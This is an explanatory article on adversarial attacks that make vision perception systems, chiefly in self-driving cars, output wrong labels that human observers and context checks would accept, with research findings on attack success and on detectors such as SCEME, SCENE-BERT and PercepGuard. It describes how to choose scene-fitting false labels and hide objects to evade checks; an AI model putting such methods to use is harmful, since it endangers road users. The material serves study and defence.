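# Adversarial misclassifications that look plausible to human observers

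## What a plausible misclassification is

A plausible misclassification is a wrong output from a perception system that an observer, with the information available, would accept as right. Some other wrong outputs are so absurd that anyone watching would catch them. A perception system is software that turns data from cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) or medical scanners into labels, boxes or tracks that a person or another program acts on. All such systems make mistakes, and since 2013 researchers have also known how to cause mistakes in neural networks on purpose, by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the software gives a wrong answer.

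A self-driving car approaches a junction with a stop sign, a painted stop line and a zebra crossing. The person in the driver's seat is watching a screen that labels each object the software finds. Suppose the screen labels the stop sign a horse. Anyone who looks through the windscreen will see a red octagon on a pole and know the label is wrong. A person who looks only at the screen may find it odd that a horse at the kerb isn't moving.

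Now suppose the label is "speed limit 45". Speed-limit signs are common, so the label alone is not surprising. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that people would still spot the error, since a speed-limit sign does not usually stand beside a zebra crossing. That seems right for someone studying a photograph, but a driver has much less time, and the paper's experiments tested software rather than people.

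In the last version the label is "give way". Give-way signs belong at junctions, and the car slows down as it should. The watcher has to compare the sign itself with the screen to catch the mistake. The car may roll through a junction where it should stop.

Researchers have studied the speed-limit example for years, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists it among the well-known cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The horse and give-way sign examples are hypothetical and included for comparison.

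### Labels, boxes and confidence

The simplest perception system is a classifier. It takes an image and computes a score for every class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Neural networks usually pass their raw scores z through a function called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are all positive and sum to one, and displays commonly report the largest as the model's confidence. The formula only compares the listed classes with each other, and a wrong class can score far above the rest. A value of 0.97 for "give way" therefore isn't guaranteed to mean a 97 per cent chance of being right, although it looks that way. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, a car-industry paper on highly automated driving, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) warn that modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes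 attach high confidence to false predictions. An observer who treats the number as evidence will then trust the wrong label too much.

A street contains many objects, so cars use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that might contain something and then classify each region. One-stage detectors such as YOLO skip the proposal step and run faster. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame to estimate each object's path and speed.

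Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers can. Li and colleagues distinguish between miscategorisation, where the detector gives an object the wrong class, hiding, where it misses an object, and appearing, where it reports an object that is not there. Hiding gives a human observer the least reason to object, because a display that omits a pedestrian looks the same as one showing an empty road.

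### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. Write x for the image, y for its true label and δ for the change. The loss L is the number that training tries to make small: it is low when the model's output agrees with the true label and high when it does not. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the standard form of the problem:

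δ_adv = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

In words, the attacker looks for the change, no bigger than a budget ε, that pushes the output furthest from the truth. The norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change δ. For p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, for p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and for p = 0 it is, by convention, the number of values changed.

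Any wrong answer satisfies this formula. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls an attack untargeted if any result f(x + δ) ≠ y will do, where f is the model. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. At the junction, an untargeted attacker would accept the horse, the speed limit or the give-way sign, whichever the search found. A targeted attacker could aim for the give-way sign, which is harder but makes it possible to choose an error because it will look right. Neither definition includes a term for the scene or the person watching.

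The budget ε is a poor proxy for whether people can see a change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting most images sideways by one pixel is a large change by any of these norms, although a person would hardly notice it. Whether people can tell two images apart also depends on how long they have to view them and whether they have any reason to look for a difference.

### Four things that can look right or wrong

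An observer can find fault with the input, the label, how the label fits the scene, or how the label changes over time. An attack that seems plausible in one of these respects may seem implausible in another.

Stealth is the degree to which an altered input (the sign, face or scan as a person would see it) looks unaltered or ordinary. A sign with stickers on it, for example, is visibly altered but looks ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of stealth requirements. The strictest is that nobody can tell the altered input from the original. A looser one is that the content is preserved, so that a picture of a given person still clearly shows that person. Looser still, the input only has to look like a real one, whatever it started from, or carry some required content, as a spam email must carry its advertisement. With no requirement, the attacker can submit anything. In 2018, they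 looked for a real product whose attacker would need to meet the strictest requirement and found no compelling case.

The label can look wrong when compared with the object. Every misclassification looks wrong to an observer who sees the object clearly and knows what it is, so plausibility usually depends on distance, haste, a poor picture or the lack of any picture. The altered image may also mislead the person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) allows for this by defining an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people would avoid that mistake. A definition that treated human judgment as always correct would rule out adversarial examples for humans.

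Scene consistency is agreement between a label and the other objects, the place, the motion and the physics around it. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) includes a simulated attack that relabels the car in front as a stop sign. A stop sign is an ordinary object, but one moving along the lane ahead does not fit the scene. A correct label can also fail to fit. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) describes a program that flagged a real boat as a likely attack because it was out of place. The same paper acknowledges that an attack that fits the context will get past a context check.

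A sequence of frames contains evidence that no single frame does. In another of the 2024 driving cases, the software correctly identifies a stop sign for three frames and the car begins to slow, but from the fourth frame the attacker changes the label to a speed-limit sign. This change is implausible because road signs do not turn into other signs as a car approaches. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a monitor that looks for flickering, because an object should not keep vanishing and returning in successive frames. Motion can also contradict a label that never changes, as when a "person" moves like a car. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies this kind of test to disguised uncrewed vessels.

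The observer may never see the flicker. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested cars on sale in the United States and found that their sign-recognition systems commonly store a sign's type and position until the car has passed it. An attack that invents a sign therefore needs to succeed only once, while an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time the system tries to detect it. In 28 of their 30 hiding tests across four vehicle models, the attack had no effect. They did not test relabelling in those cars, so their results don't show how often a stop sign would be misread as something else. A wrong label, once stored, would presumably stay there and look steady to the observer.

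### Who is watching, and what they can see

Some observers see only the input. Gilmer and colleagues imagine guards at an entrance where cameras compare faces with a list of banned people. The guards watch for strange behaviour and covered faces, but they do not know who is on the list, so they cannot judge whether the software classified a face correctly. A disguise gets past them if it looks like an ordinary face.

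Other observers, such as a controller with a map of labelled icons, see only the output. They cannot compare a label with the object it describes, but they can check whether it fits the other labels and whether it stays the same over time. The give-way sign passes both checks.

An observer who sees both the input and the software's output can catch an error by comparing them. In a variant of the entrance example, the software has to match each visitor to someone on an approved list, and the guard can check the visitor against the matching photograph. Gilmer and colleagues add that a guard who does not bother to check is in the same position as the other guards. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. A study that shows people altered images and asks whether anything looks strange measures stealth, but does not test whether the same people would accept the wrong label.

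Time differs even more than information does. The periods below are rough orders of magnitude for typical work, not measurements.

| Observer | What they usually have | Time to object |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or safety operator | The road, and perhaps a display | Seconds |
| Radiologist | The scan and the software's marks on it | Minutes |
| Security analyst | Cases that the software passes on | Minutes to hours |
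| Auditor | Logs of outputs, sometimes a sample of inputs | Days to weeks |
| Accident investigator | Recorded video, sensor data and outputs together | Months |

NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed inputs to human analysts when its model marked them as uncertain. Among 4,600 such inputs, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring. This kind of review can't catch errors the model makes with confidence, because those inputs never reach an analyst.

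Drivers are limited by how little time they have to check what the system is doing. In March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the US transport accident investigators, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been glancing down towards her phone, looked back at the road about one second before impact. The investigators could later review the recorded video and detections without that time pressure.

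### Chance, nature and intent

In Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in Tempe, which involved no attack, the system never correctly classified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that for about five seconds the label alternated between vehicle, bike and unknown object. None of these labels is absurd on a road at night, and "bike" is partly correct. It was the sequence of labels that looked wrong. The full NTSB report explains that the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its classification changed. Uber changed this after the crash.

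This was a natural error, a misclassification of an ordinary input with no attacker involved. It differs from a random failure, such as a broken chip or connector, which happens by chance at a rate engineers can estimate. Car makers have separate standards for the two. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, while its companion ISO 21448 covers systems that perform inadequately even though every part works as built. Even so, engineers often treat natural errors as random by measuring the share of test images the software gets wrong and using it as a failure rate.

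A deliberate error breaks this link, because someone has picked the input and perhaps the label too. The underlying weakness may be the same as in an accidental error. Sämann and colleagues class dust, raindrops and squashed insects on the lens with adversarial attacks as "lack of robustness", since both disturb the input and can upset the output. NIST separates them by intent and leaves ordinary inaccuracy outside its taxonomy. Neither approach helps the person at the screen tell them apart, because a false give-way sign looks the same whether dirt or an attacker produced it. Not every wrong label does harm. Sämann and colleagues reserve "failure" for a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as braking for no reason, and many errors never lead to one.

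### The other meaning of "plausibility"

Safety engineers already use "plausibility" to describe nearly the opposite problem. Sämann and colleagues list "lack of plausibility" as a separate weakness of neural networks, and their examples are pedestrians of impossible size or in physically impossible places. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, reserve the category for confident outputs that violate physics or common sense, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, and rate it separately from robustness in their risk tables. An adversarial give-way sign belongs under robustness in that scheme, because its output is entirely plausible.

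The engineering term "plausibility check" follows the same usage. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) describes these checks as comparing what a system perceives with a range of expected outcomes. Such a check can catch the floating pedestrian, but it will pass the give-way sign unless someone has specified which sign to expect at that junction. Pavlitska and colleagues also use "perceptually plausible" for input objects that look real enough to mislead the system, so in their paper "plausible" sometimes describes the software's input and sometimes its output.

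## How a perturbation produces a label that fits the scene

Even when an attacker doesn't choose the wrong label, it is often believable, because small changes tend to push an image into a neighbouring class, and neighbouring classes often look alike. An attacker can also choose a label that suits the surroundings, or make the software miss an object, so there is no wrong label to question.

### The nearest boundary

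A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where their labels tie for the highest score. To change the label, an attacker has to move the image across a boundary, and the smallest change that works crosses the nearest one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, worked out how to estimate the distance to each boundary. Write f_k(x) for the raw score of class k, and c for the label the model gives the unaltered image x. The distance to the boundary with class k is roughly

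d_k = |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂

The numerator is the gap between the two scores. The gradient ∇f_k(x) gives how quickly the score of class k rises or falls as each pixel value changes, so the denominator measures how quickly a well-chosen change to the image can close the gap. The formula is exact if every score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. For a neural network, it is an approximation that holds close to x.

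Suppose a traffic-sign classifier, given an image of a 60 limit sign, assigns the label "60 limit" a score of 8.0. The figures in this example are invented.

| Wrong label | Score | Gap | Gradient norm | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 limit | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4 | 1.75 |

The smallest change that causes a misclassification makes the classifier label the sign an 80 limit. Getting the label "stop" takes a change three and a half times as large. The 80 limit starts with a high score because the two signs share a red ring, a white disc and a final zero, and features that count towards one label probably count towards the other. This resemblance would also make the 80 limit easier for a driver to believe than "stop".

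The formula does not account for appearance, though. If we add a class "horse" with a score of 2.0 and a gradient norm of 15, its boundary is 6.0 / 15 = 0.4 away, nearer than the boundary for the 80 limit. The smallest change that alters the label then produces an absurd one. Finding out how often real networks behave like this requires measurement.

The distances can be very small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a network called GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs commonly used with 1,000 classes, and found changes that averaged about 0.2 per cent of the size of the image, measured by the p = 2 norm. GoogLeNet is now old, but the distance formula is still used. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning, with an adversary who picks the nearest boundary, to work out how robust a classifier can be.

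### Which wrong labels result

In the opening illustration of *DeepFool*, the smallest change to a picture switched its label from "whale" to "turtle". A cruder method needed a larger change to produce the same label. Whales and turtles are both sea animals, and either label might pass for a dark shape in the water, but one picture can't show how often this happens.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted the wrong labels on a much larger scale. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, attacked one network at a time, and studied the 289,244 altered images that also fooled another network. Both of their attacks steer the first network towards a selected class, but the second network's wrong label is rarely that class. In 71.1 per cent of cases, the second network had already ranked the wrong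 label in its top five for the unaltered photograph. Because the correct label held first place, only four of the 999 wrong labels could be in that top five.

They also checked whether the wrong label stayed in the same group of the ImageNet hierarchy, which sorts classes by meaning. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the share that would stay in the group if the errors were spread evenly over all the other classes.

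| Group of the original | Classes in group | Errors that stayed in group | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Dogs were mostly misclassified as other dogs, partly because there are 130 canine classes. The results for felines are better evidence that errors tend to stay within a category, because half of the errors on felines stayed within just 13 classes. Errors on mechanisms stayed within their category barely more often than if they had been spread evenly across all classes, perhaps because things with a similar function need not look similar. Even so, 63.8 per cent of the errors on mechanisms were labels from the network's original top five, so they were close to the right label in the network's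 ranking, though not in the hierarchy.

Ozbulak and colleagues describe many of these errors as plausible misclassifications. They based this on the hierarchy and the rankings and did not ask people. Most people would accept one terrier labelled as another, but almost anyone would object to an ambulance labelled as a sports car, even though those two classes also belong to the same group.

More recent work shows that the pattern depends on the attack and on how the network was trained. *Almost for Free* (2026) used an untargeted attack that passes photographs through a small image filter, tuned on 1,000 examples. With mild distortion, 39.1 per cent of the successful attacks on a ResNet network gave the label "window screen". With stronger distortion, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1 per cent. An even spread would give each class 0.1 per cent. A filter tuned on many photographs isn't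 fitted to the nearest boundary of each one, and it may add a texture that the network associates with wire mesh. The repeated labels would soon look suspicious to anyone reading a log of the results.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for decision boundaries around 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each image they found the nearest boundary, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. In a network with ordinary training, the change needed to reach a boundary was still hard to see in the fiftieth direction. The nearest boundary is therefore only slightly nearer than many others, and an attack that misses it may still succeed with a small change.

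Paiton and colleagues then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, a common defence in which the network learns from attacked images. After adversarial training, the classes near an image were more varied for eight of the ten classes, and they conclude that nearness then reflects similarity of meaning less well. If that holds for larger systems, the defence makes errors rarer and the remaining ones easier for a person to spot. However, the ten classes are as different as frogs and ships, so the result is weak evidence about classes as similar as 60 and 80 speed limit signs.

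There is also evidence that images that look nothing alike can have similar representations, which are the sets of numbers a network computes from images and uses to choose its answers. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) studied vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, on medical images. It found that changes too slight to notice could make one image's representation match that of a very different image. An attacker who can do this isn't limited to targets that resemble the original image.

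### Aiming for a similar label

A targeted attacker can choose a label that looks like the true one. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, found this easier than forcing an absurd label. They ranked labels by similarity of meaning using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and aimed for either the label most similar to the true one or the least similar. Across three older image classifiers, five attacks produced the similar label in 55 per cent of attempts on average and the dissimilar one in 39 per cent.

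Those averages combine weak and strong attacks, whose results differ greatly. Against one of the classifiers, EfficientNetV2-B0, a simple one-step attack reached the similar label 27 per cent of the time and the dissimilar one 1 per cent of the time. It changed the label in 88 per cent of cases whichever of the two it was aimed at. A weak attack aimed at a dissimilar label therefore usually causes an error, but not the intended one. The strongest attack, which refines its change over many steps, reached either kind of label almost every time, so for a capable attacker with full access to the model, a plausible label is no harder to produce than a dissimilar one.

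Some labels are also harder to force than others, whatever the original image. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports an average success rate of 93.6 per cent for "bicycle" and 40.5 per cent for "road". The paper explains that networks recognise some classes by colours or broad patterns that a small change can't easily imitate. The rate for "road" also varied from 14.6 per cent on a ResNet to 93.1 per cent on a vision transformer, so the label that best suits a scene may be much harder to force on one system than on another.

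### Labels that suit their surroundings

A wrong label can fit a scene even if the thing it names doesn't look like the real object. At a junction with a stop line and a zebra crossing, an attacker could choose a label that commonly occurs alongside those markings, such as "give way" rather than "horse".

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, describe three sources of context that anyone can measure in a large collection of photographs:

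- Co-occurrence is the probability p(c_j | c_i) that an object of class j appears in a picture that contains one of class i. In their illustration, the figure for a chair given a table is 0.46.
- Relative position is the distance between the centres of two objects. They divide it by the diagonal of the picture so that large and small pictures are comparable.
- Relative size is the height and width of one object when the other is present, again divided by the diagonal.

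A label can fit a scene in one respect but not another. A traffic cone belongs on a street, for example, but not if its box is as tall as the lorry beside it. The label "person" fits easily into most scenes, because people appear in photographs with almost everything. Cai and colleagues compared the co-occurrence patterns of the 20 classes that two standard collections share and found an average correlation of 0.90, so an attacker could learn which labels fit without seeing the victim's own data.

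In their experiments, they picked the false label at random from classes absent from the picture, then altered the surroundings to suit the label rather than choosing a label to suit the surroundings. To pass off a television monitor as a sofa, for example, they also made the detector report a pot plant that wasn't there. They call such added objects and relabelled neighbours "helper objects".

They compared this with an attack on the chosen object alone, and with one whose helpers had random labels and positions. The table gives the average success rate on six detectors that they had not used to design the perturbations. The averages come from the paper's individual results for the middle of three perturbation sizes.

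| Photographs | Object alone | Random helpers | Helpers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20 classes) | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| MS COCO (80 classes) | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |

The paper presents this as evidence for the value of context, and helpers that fit the scene did do better on average than random ones. But random helpers account for about two thirds of the improvement on the first collection and nearly four fifths on the second. Some of their effect may come from extra attempts, since the method tries the unseen detector again after each new helper. On a few detectors in the COCO tests, random helpers did as well or slightly better. Context seems to make a false label a little easier to force, but most of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the neighbouring objects in any way.

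An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the false label in roughly the right place. No human observers took part. A sofa with a pot plant would look ordinary to someone who sees only the detector's output, and probably more convincing than a sofa alone, but someone who can also see the room has two mistakes to notice instead of one.

### Missing objects

A detector reports an object only when its confidence passes a threshold, so a perturbation can hide the object by pushing the confidence below that threshold. "Nothing there" therefore behaves like one more neighbouring class. If a pedestrian is far away or half hidden by a parked car, the detector's confidence may already be only just above the threshold.

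*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* treats a detector's output as a sentence, with one word for each object and its rough position. Relabelling an object puts a wrong word into the sentence, while hiding an object removes a word. If a car's software finds only eleven of the twelve people on a crossing, the car could hit the twelfth, but the eleven still make an ordinary street scene, and "person" still appears alongside the labels it normally does. People in crowds also often block one another from view, so a box that disappears is not strange in itself.

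Other omissions leave a gap that an observer could notice, such as a bicycle moving along the road without a rider or a line of cars steering around an empty patch of tarmac. An omission is most plausible when nothing else in the scene depends on the missing object.

Attackers can also cause omissions by accident. In one example from Cai and colleagues, an attempt to turn a cow into a sofa without helper objects made the detector report nothing where the cow stood. Cai and colleagues counted this as a failure because no sofa appeared. But a person watching the output would find a field with one fewer cow much easier to believe than a field with a sofa in it. Success rates for targeted attacks leave out errors like this one, so they can understate how many plausible errors an attack causes.

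### False accounts of a whole scene

Vision-language models take in both images and text. To classify an image, such a model maps the image and each candidate label to points on the same high-dimensional sphere, then picks the label whose point is closest to the image's. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting regions, in which the boundary between any two labels runs halfway between their points. A change in the image can alter the label only by moving the image's point across one of these boundaries. Labels with related meanings tend to have points close together, which is a reason to expect lookalike errors here too, although the geometry alone doesn't guarantee them.

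Many vision-language models also write whole descriptions, and a single perturbation could make an entire description false. If an attacker makes the model's representation of a busy street match that of an empty car park, the model may describe painted bays, a ticket machine and no pedestrians. These details will be consistent with each other because they all fit a car park. The model also bases each word on the words before it, which makes later sentences more likely to agree with an early mistake. Someone who reads the description without seeing the street would find no contradiction in it.

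The experiments on medical images make this a reasonable worry because they matched representations across very different pictures, but they did not test models that write descriptions. Success rates for single labels don't show how often an attack on such a model would work, because the errors in a false description have to be consistent with each other throughout.

### From image files to real objects

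Researchers measured all of these success rates on image files they had altered directly. In a survey table of 50 classical attack methods, Yan and Yin mark only two as physical. They compiled the table to cover digital methods, so it understates the share of physical attacks, but it includes most of the attacks that produced these rates.

Cai and colleagues spread their changes over the whole picture, which is possible for someone who can edit the image file, but someone with a sticker can alter only the object. The smallest change that produces a new label moves the image barely across the decision boundary, so a different camera angle or a passing cloud could undo it. A physical change has to survive such variation, so it usually has to be larger and easier to see. Cai and colleagues note that patches, which cover part of the picture with a printed pattern, work very well against some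 detectors but are obvious to anyone looking.

Helper objects would be even harder to arrange on a real street, because the attacker would have to make the model misclassify several objects at once from the same viewpoint. Hiding an object also has to keep working over time, which is partly why it mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on production cars.

The success rates therefore shouldn't be taken as rates for attacks on the road. The same labels are probably still close to each other there, since a 60 limit sign resembles an 80 limit sign however the image is altered, but a large physical change may push the image past the nearest class into a less plausible one. Digital results apply more directly where an attacker can reach the data, such as scans in a hospital archive or video on its way from a camera to a control room.

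## How automated checks judge whether a label fits the scene

A consistency check is a program that compares a perception system's output with the rest of the scene and flags mismatches. Most learn from ordinary scenes, so they don't need examples of attacks. Some use only information about which objects appear together. Others use movement, shape or a second sensor, and can sometimes catch a wrong label even when the labeled object would be plausible in the scene.

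### Comparing a region with its surroundings

Li and colleagues built a check called SCEME for the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, which usually proposes several regions for the same object. The detector describes each region with a list of numbers, r, which SCEME uses.

SCEME first links every region to every other region and to a node representing the whole picture. It then updates each region's description using information passed along these links. During training, it learns that regions on the same object should be consistent with each other, that certain objects occur together in typical positions and sizes, and that objects have typical backgrounds and settings.

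SCEME then writes a context profile for each region:

x = [r, γ_u1, γ_u2, γ_r1, γ_r2]

The four γ terms are "gates", lists of numbers that set how much of a region's own description is kept in the update and how much the incoming information changes it. Two apply to information from the other regions and two to information from the whole picture. The profile therefore combines the region's appearance with information about its surroundings.

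The next component is an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress its input into a shorter code and rebuild the input from it. Li and colleagues trained a separate auto-encoder for each class on profiles from clean pictures. Each learns to rebuild profiles of its own class well and tends to rebuild those of other classes badly.

To check a region, SCEME passes its profile x to A_c, the auto-encoder for the detector's label c. If the reconstruction error, the difference between x and A_c(x), exceeds a threshold, SCEME raises an alarm. The profile of a stop sign mislabelled "speed limit" goes to the speed-limit auto-encoder, which was not trained to reconstruct a sign with a stop line and a zebra crossing around it. "Background" has an auto-encoder too, so SCEME also checks regions where the detector found no object.

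### What the scores mean

The threshold sets both the hit rate (the share of altered regions that SCEME flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean regions it flags). Lowering the threshold raises both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered region gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect check.

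Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two collections of photographs, against attacks that mislabeled, hid or invented objects using either faint noise or sticker-like patterns. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 in nine of the twelve combinations. The lowest was 0.869, for objects invented with faint noise. The researchers added the sticker patterns digitally, so the tests did not include the effects of printing the patterns or photographing them with a real camera.

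Much of this success does not depend on the surroundings. When Li and colleagues gave the auto-encoders only the region's description r, the AUC for detecting wrong labels caused by faint noise was 0.866 on PASCAL VOC and 0.901 on MS COCO, compared with 0.938 and 0.959 for the full profile. Because r includes some of the area around the object, this test does not fully separate the object from its surroundings. But a simpler model that used only which objects occur together scored 0.675 and 0.605 on the same attacks. SCEME seems to catch many errors because the object doesn't look like its label. This helps it detect a wrong label that fits the scene, but not one that also resembles the object.

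An AUC doesn't give the hit rate at a false-alarm rate that anyone would tolerate. For 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had misclassified, Li and colleagues report both:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, full profile | Hit rate, region's description only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

Context matters most in the top row, where the check has to be nearly free of false alarms. The 0.1 per cent rate applies to each region, so the rate for a whole picture is higher. If a picture had 100 clean regions and their errors were independent, SCEME would raise a false alarm in about one picture in ten. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so false alarms could be frequent.

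The check can also flag the wrong object. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a false "horse" label changed the context of a real person nearby, and SCEME flagged the person. They say this happened rarely.

### Reading the scene as a sentence

SCEME requires access to the internals of one kind of detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, by Yin and colleagues (2021), describes SCENE-BERT, which uses only the detector's list of labels and boxes, so it also works with other detectors, including YOLO. SCENE-BERT represents a scene as a sentence in which each word combines an object's class with its square in a three-by-three grid, so the 80 classes of MS COCO give a vocabulary of 720 words.

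Yin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences made from correctly labelled photographs. The training task was to cover some words and predict them from the rest. To check a new picture, SCENE-BERT covers one object at a time and asks how strongly the other objects suggest the word underneath. The score for the whole picture is the lowest of these:

score = min_i f(word i | all the other words)

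Taking the minimum means one badly placed object is enough to make the picture suspicious, even if the rest is ordinary. The researchers left out photographs with a single object because a sentence about one object has no context.

The results depend heavily on the kind of attack. The table gives the AUC for whole pictures, alongside SCEME's scores from the same study.

| Check and detector | Photographs | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
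|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCENE-BERT, Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| SCENE-BERT, YOLO | PASCAL VOC | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| SCENE-BERT, Faster R-CNN | MS COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| SCENE-BERT, YOLO | MS COCO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| SCEME, Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

On MS COCO, where pictures contain more objects, SCENE-BERT detected hidden objects barely better than chance, because a crowd with one person missing still looks ordinary. SCEME can do better because it still examines the region containing the hidden object.

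SCENE-BERT caught some errors that SCEME missed, including a peacock labelled as a boat and a horse labelled as a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders sometimes rely too much on appearance. But SCENE-BERT also flagged a real boat, which was close to a cow with a person lying on it. Boats and cows appeared together rarely or never in the training photographs, and a score based on how often objects occur together cannot distinguish a correct label in an unusual scene from an error.

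### A threshold at a junction

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a check has learned from 1,000 junction scenes, of which 20 contain a speed-limit sign and 100 contain a give-way sign. It flags any sign that appears in fewer than 5 per cent of junction scenes.

If an attacker makes the software read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the automated check raises an alarm because speed-limit signs appear in only 2 per cent of the scenes. If the attacker chooses "give way" instead, the label passes because give-way signs appear in 10 per cent.

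Raising the threshold to 12 per cent would catch the second error, but the check would also flag every real give-way sign. False alarms in the 1,000 ordinary scenes would rise from 20 to as many as 120. If attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false, and the people receiving them would have good reason to stop checking them.

More detailed context can work better than a stricter threshold. Suppose 400 of the junctions have a solid stop line, and only four of those have a give-way sign. The chance of a give-way sign at a junction with a stop line is then 1 per cent, so the original threshold catches the error. This method requires software that reads the line correctly, and it doesn't help where the paint has worn away.

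### Errors that respect context

Yin and colleagues say their check can't detect errors that fit the context, and they describe this as a fundamental limit. The cases it missed include a person labelled as a horse in a scene with another person, and a keyboard labelled as a laptop beside a real laptop. *ADC* (2021) later confirmed that attackers can defeat context checks. The AUC scores average over all the wrong labels in a test, so they don't show how often a check catches labels that an attacker has chosen to fit the scene.

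Yin and colleagues reply that context still narrows an attacker's options, and that an attack is likely to be harder if it has to fit the context. At the junction, the check does rule out the labels "horse" and "speed limit". How much harder the attack becomes depends on which labels remain. Results from Filus and Cruz-Duarte suggest that having to choose "give way" adds little difficulty for a strong attacker with full access to the model. The restriction should matter more when the attack is weak or the only fitting label is hard to force.

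They also argue that errors which fit the scene tend to do less harm. A car that mistakes a bus for another car will still avoid it, and they suggest that reading "stop" as "give way" may not cause an accident. The bus example is fair, but the sign example is less reassuring because authorities often put stop signs where drivers can't see crossing traffic well enough to give way safely. Failing to detect a pedestrian fits the scene just as well as either error, and could be fatal.

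### Movement that contradicts the label

A single picture is often not enough to tell whether a label is right. If the software labels an object directly ahead of the car as a person, it may be a person crossing while the car waits, or it may be another car with the wrong label. Movement over a few frames would usually distinguish the two cases.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a check called PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's label fits the way its bounding box moves and changes shape. A tracker records the object's box in every frame as four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. PercepGuard feeds this sequence to a recurrent neural network, which processes the boxes in order while keeping a running summary. The network predicts the object's class from the boxes alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if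 the prediction differs from the detector's label.

On real driving videos, about five frames were enough and the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent. The videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second of movement. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds, but that figure is for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The false-alarm rate applies to each tracked object, so a street with 20 tracked objects would produce one false alarm on average.

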